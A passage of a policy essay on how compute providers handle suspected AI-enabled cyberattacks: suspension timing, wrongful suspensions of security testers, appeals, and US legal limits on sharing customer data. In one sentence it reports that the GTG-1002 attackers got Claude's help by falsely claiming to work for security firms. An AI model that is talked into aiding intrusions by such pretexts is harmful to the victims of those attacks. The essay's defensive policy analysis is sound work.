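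Cutting power is rarely necessary, because a provider can normally stop a rented machine in seconds through its own control system. Cutting power might make sense if the attacker had taken over that system, or if the owner of a private cluster refused to cooperate and a court had authorised the shutdown. Even then, malware already on victims' computers could keep working, and the attacker might have another copy of the model elsewhere.

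### Acting early or watching longer

A provider that suspends the first account it finds may stop part of an attack, but it also tells the attacker which account it has found. If the provider keeps watching instead, it may discover the rest of the operation, but the attacker gets closer to a victim in the meantime.

Suppose an operation has 20 accounts and investigators know about two. Each day of watching reveals three more, but carries a 5% chance that the attacker breaks into a target. The investigators would find all 20 accounts after six days, but the chance of a break-in over that time would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). If they quietly warned the likely targets and this reduced the daily chance to 1%, the six-day risk would fall to about 6%. Watching is therefore much easier to justify when investigators know whom to warn.

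Defenders often won't be sure what they are seeing, and an AI agent may leave them only hours to act, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. The attack on Hugging Face is another reason to act early. Before it happened, OpenAI had noticed suspicious scanning but let an evaluation continue.

A sensible default would be for the provider to watch the account only for a fixed period, make someone responsible for ending the monitoring, and end it at once if the attacker enters a victim's network. The provider could slow the account in the meantime. Police may want the provider to wait longer so they can identify the people involved, but the provider and the potential victims bear most of the risk.

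### Security testers and wrongful suspensions

Security testers are among the customers a provider is most likely to suspend by mistake, because their authorised work looks much like an attack. A provider can ask a tester for the signed authorisation and confirm it with the target, using contact details from the target's own website. The tester's word is not enough, since the people behind GTG-1002 persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms.

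Researchers who scan the whole internet can't get permission from every network. Many publish their IP addresses and let network owners opt out. A provider could register these researchers in advance, but it should still watch them, because an attacker could register too.

Losing a cloud account can be disastrous for an honest customer. In May 2024, a mistake at Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members could not see their accounts for about a week. A wrongful suspension could have a similar effect. The customer would probably bear most of the cost, because cloud contracts usually allow immediate suspension for security reasons and limit the damages a provider must pay.

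Providers can reasonably object to explaining every suspension in detail, because attackers would learn how to avoid the next one. But a customer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give customers reasons when they suspend accounts over illegal content or breaches of their terms, with some exceptions. A provider could at least say whether the problem concerns identity, payment or traffic, and what proof would resolve it.

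A fair appeal would also need a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. While the appeal is open, the provider should pause the customer's machines rather than delete them. Even a day offline may be too long for a hospital or an online shop, so the provider could restore the main service first and keep blocking suspicious outgoing traffic.

Sharing flags makes mistakes more serious. If four providers act on the same false flag, the customer may not be able to find another provider. An exchange should therefore send corrections as quickly as warnings and let old flags expire. It should also share the evidence behind each flag so that providers can decide for themselves.

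### Privacy, competition and liability

Companies worry that they could be sued for sharing data about customers. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability for sharing signs of cyber threats if they follow its terms. Congress has extended the law only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in support. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech.

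Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover the earliest warnings. Malicious scanning clearly counts as a sign of a threat, but an order for 16 GPUs contains no information about an attack. A company that shares its suspicions when a customer acquires computing would therefore have the weakest legal protection when a warning could be most useful.

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the law in 2015 because it gave companies immunity for passing personal information to the government. The ACE would make this concern stronger, because the shared data might include chat logs and records of a model's reasoning. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest methods such as secure multi-party computation, which lets companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. These methods add cost and complexity, and someone still has to look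 at the actual records before suspending a customer.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing technical data. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A shared list of banned customers would be riskier, because competitors could use it to jointly refuse business.

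Security agencies would like faster access to customer records, since an attacker may abandon a server before investigators can get a court order. Under the Stored Communications Act, American investigators can generally obtain a customer's name, payment details and connection records with a subpoena, but need a warrant to read stored messages. A provider may share records other than message contents with another company, but can't give them to the government voluntarily except in cases such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. So if government agencies joined the ACE, its other members might be unable to share some records that they could otherwise lawfully give one another.

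The same law lets investigators require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and extend that period once, while they seek legal permission to see the records. Preservation would address much of the agencies' concern about speed without giving them customers' data on the basis of a warning alone.
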